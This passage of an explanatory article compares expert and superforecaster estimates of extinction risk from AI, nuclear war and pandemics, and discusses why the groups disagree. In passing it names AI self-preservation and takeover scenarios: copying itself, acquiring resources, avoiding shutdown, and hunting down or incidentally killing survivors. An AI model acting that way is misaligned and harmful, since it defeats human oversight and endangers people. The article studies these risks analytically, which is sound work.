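| Superforecasters, engineered disease | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Superforecasters, nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Experts, AI | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Experts, engineered disease | 3% | 1% | 33% |
| Experts, nuclear war | 8% | 0.55% | 7% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but only a fifth as likely to cause extinction. Similarly, participants in the 2008 survey gave nuclear war and an engineered pandemic a 10 percent chance each of killing a billion people, and AI only 5 percent. They also gave AI a 5 percent chance of causing extinction, which suggests they expected any AI that killed a billion people to kill everyone. The tournament's experts, however, ranked AI first for catastrophe as well as extinction.

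Nuclear war is unlikely to kill everyone. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, forecasters noted that a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and that nobody would target the Arctic tundra or isolated Pacific islands. Extinction would probably require a severe nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. Forecasters disagreed about whether even a global war would cause one. A pandemic might also miss remote islands. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests that AI ranked first among extinction risks because it could deliberately hunt down the survivors.

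Some forecasters replied that an AI would have little reason to make the effort to find people who lived so remotely. That is a fair answer if the AI would have to hunt people down, but it could also kill them as a side effect without finding them, for instance by using up resources they need or cooling the planet to suit its machines. The categories also overlap, because extinction caused by an engineered virus that an AI released would count toward the estimate for AI.

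### Why argument changed so few minds

After four months of discussion, the two groups still disagreed about as much as before. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the lack of feedback on distant forecasts, which lets people safely look for evidence that supports what they already think. Participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried other people were. The explanation also applies to the sceptics, because they lacked feedback on their forecasts for 2100 too.

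The debate also had ordinary problems. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, recalled that it was spread over 59 questions and that he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Many superforecasters told him, in effect, that recent AI progress was hype. Another participant usually waited more than a week for a reply and by then had forgotten what the discussion was about. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

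A second project tested whether better conversation would narrow the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of work in the spring of 2023 by eleven people who were concerned about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The concerned group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent.

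Poor debate therefore can't be the main reason for the disagreement, at least among people like these. The organisers chose them because they disagreed strongly, and people with less settled views might have changed their views more.

The two groups also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best questions they found was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger says that the sceptics gave this about a 1 percent chance. If it happened, their estimate of the danger would rise from 0.1 to 1 percent. Yet the participants' own forecasts implied that learning the answer to one of the best questions would close only about 5 percent of the gap between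 the groups.

The two groups disagreed mostly about later events. Both gave a chance of around 90 percent that by 2100 AI would outperform people at the mental work in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields. But asked when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world, the concerned group gave a median answer of 2045 and the sceptics gave 2450. The sceptics saw a 30 percent chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, such as extinction or a huge fall in population, and the concerned group saw a 40 percent chance.

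These sceptics thus regard the danger as distant but real. Their view is hardest to defend where it assumes a wait of more than three centuries after machines have overtaken people at nearly all mental work. Some of them pointed to physical abilities and to the many niche tasks that would still need people, but these could explain a delay of decades more easily than one of centuries. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the example of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived.

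### Who has been right so far

By 2025 the organisers knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress. Experts had given an average probability of 24.6 percent, and superforecasters 9.7 percent, to the actual outcomes for AI on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and for the date of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, which experts had given an 8.6 percent chance and superforecasters 2.3 percent.

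Experts were right to expect fast progress in AI, but that does not necessarily make their higher estimates of extinction more trustworthy. They may expect all technology to advance quickly, since they were also too optimistic about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical individual did no better than a forecast that nothing would change.

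The correlations between forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, so the superforecasters' record is a poor reason to prefer their low figure for AI. Their mistakes about AI also give reason to doubt the part of that figure that depends on how soon powerful AI arrives. For example, superforecasters gave only a 1 percent chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and experts gave 9 percent, both of which now look much too low.

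### What the numbers are worth

Forecasters usually start with a base rate, or how often something has happened before. They could do this for natural disease because history records many plagues. Several teams calculated that the past rate implied a 20 to 24 percent chance that a natural pathogen would kill over 1 percent of humanity by 2100. After allowing for modern medicine, superforecasters estimated about 4 percent and experts about 8 percent, which is close for this subject.

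Nuclear weapons have never killed a tenth of humanity, so the base rate for that is zero. Some forecasters used the "rule of three", which says that if an event hasn't happened in *n* years, its yearly chance is probably below 3/*n*. For the 77 years from 1945 to 2022, that gives an upper limit of 3.9 percent a year. A yearly risk that high would mean about a 95 percent chance by 2100, so the historical record rules out almost nothing. One team noted that different base rates changed the answer by a factor of ten or more. Forecasters had to rely on their judgement of near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis, but there have been no near misses for superintelligence.

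The US Congress passed a law requesting an official comparison that covered both kinds of risk. According to the Washington think tank AEI, the law defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction, which is narrower than Ord's definition. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, published in 2024, covers AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, climate change, asteroids and comets, and supervolcanoes. It estimates likelihoods only "where feasible", but for every risk it describes the causes, the uncertainties and whether the danger is likely to change in the next decade.

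This suits a comparison between asteroids, whose impacts leave craters to count, and AI, for which any percentage is a guess. But officials still have to divide a budget. Karger argues that people who debate policy already rely on unstated forecasts, and that a published figure at least gives them something definite to dispute. A number is more useful when it is tied to a decision. In Pax Sapiens' *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, experts put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 at 5 percent and expected regular reviews of safeguards against accidental launch to cut the risk by a fifth. An official could use the estimated reduction even if the 5 percent were somewhat wrong.

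The samples are another weakness. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes probably worry about them more than most. In the tournament, about 42 percent of the experts and 9 percent of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement where concern about existential risk is common. The risks people worry about also change with fashion. The 2008 participants gave weapons made with molecular nanotechnology a 5 percent chance of causing extinction, the same as AI, but the tournament's main questions about man-made extinction covered only AI, nuclear weapons and disease.

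Wording can matter more than any of this. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed to a survey of the public that ran alongside the tournament. When people gave their answers as odds, such as one in a thousand, instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower. An employee of the institute replied that the effect was probably smaller for experts, who already had opinions, and for superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect a thousand times smaller would still change estimates by a factor of a thousand, which is more than the gap between experts and superforecasters.

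### How far the AI figure depends on timelines

Suppose, for simplicity, that AI can cause extinction only if it becomes superintelligent. The chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is then:

chance of superintelligence by 2100 × chance of extinction by 2100 if superintelligence arrives

If superintelligence would have a 10 percent chance of causing extinction, a 30 percent chance of developing it this century gives an extinction risk of 0.3 × 0.1, or 3 percent. Raising the chance of superintelligence to 90 percent raises that risk to 9 percent. If superintelligence would have only a 1 percent chance of causing extinction, the risk rises from 0.3 to 0.9 percent. The estimate triples in both cases, so someone who thought superintelligence fairly unlikely this century and now expects it should be three times as worried, even without learning anything new about how dangerous it would be.

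The concerned group's final estimate in the second project was more than 160 times the sceptics', a gap much too large for a factor of three to explain. The two groups must therefore disagree mostly about what happens after powerful AI arrives, including how long the danger takes to develop.

A survey after the tournament gives a similar result with real forecasts. Superforecasters who took part gave a median estimate of 0.225 percent for extinction from AI by 2100, which rose to 1 percent when they assumed that AGI would exist by 2070. The experts' median rose from 2 to 6 percent. If nearly all the risk came from AGI arriving by 2070, these medians imply that superforecasters thought its arrival by then was about 23 percent likely and experts about 33 percent. The 2026 expert panel implied a chance of about 60 percent that AGI would arrive by 2065. Using 60 percent with the same conditional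 forecasts gives an extinction risk of 0.6 percent for superforecasters and 3.6 percent for experts.

However, the conditional risk may not stay fixed. If AGI arrives in 2035 instead of 2090, people have less time to prepare, and there are many more years before 2100 in which something can go wrong. Superforecasters' estimate tripled to 3 percent when the period was extended to 2200, so they evidently expected much of the danger to come long after AGI. But decades of experience with well-behaved systems would be a reason to lower the estimate.

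Even the superforecasters' original estimate of 0.38 percent is about five times the higher estimate of the chance of a civilisation-threatening asteroid impact over the same period. People who gave low figures still thought AI deserved attention. When Hadshar's colleagues asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters put nuclear war first only when they had to divide $50 billion in a hypothetical world where nobody was yet spending anything on the risks. They apparently thought AI was a smaller catastrophic risk than nuclear war but a more neglected one, which was easier to argue in 2022 than it is now.
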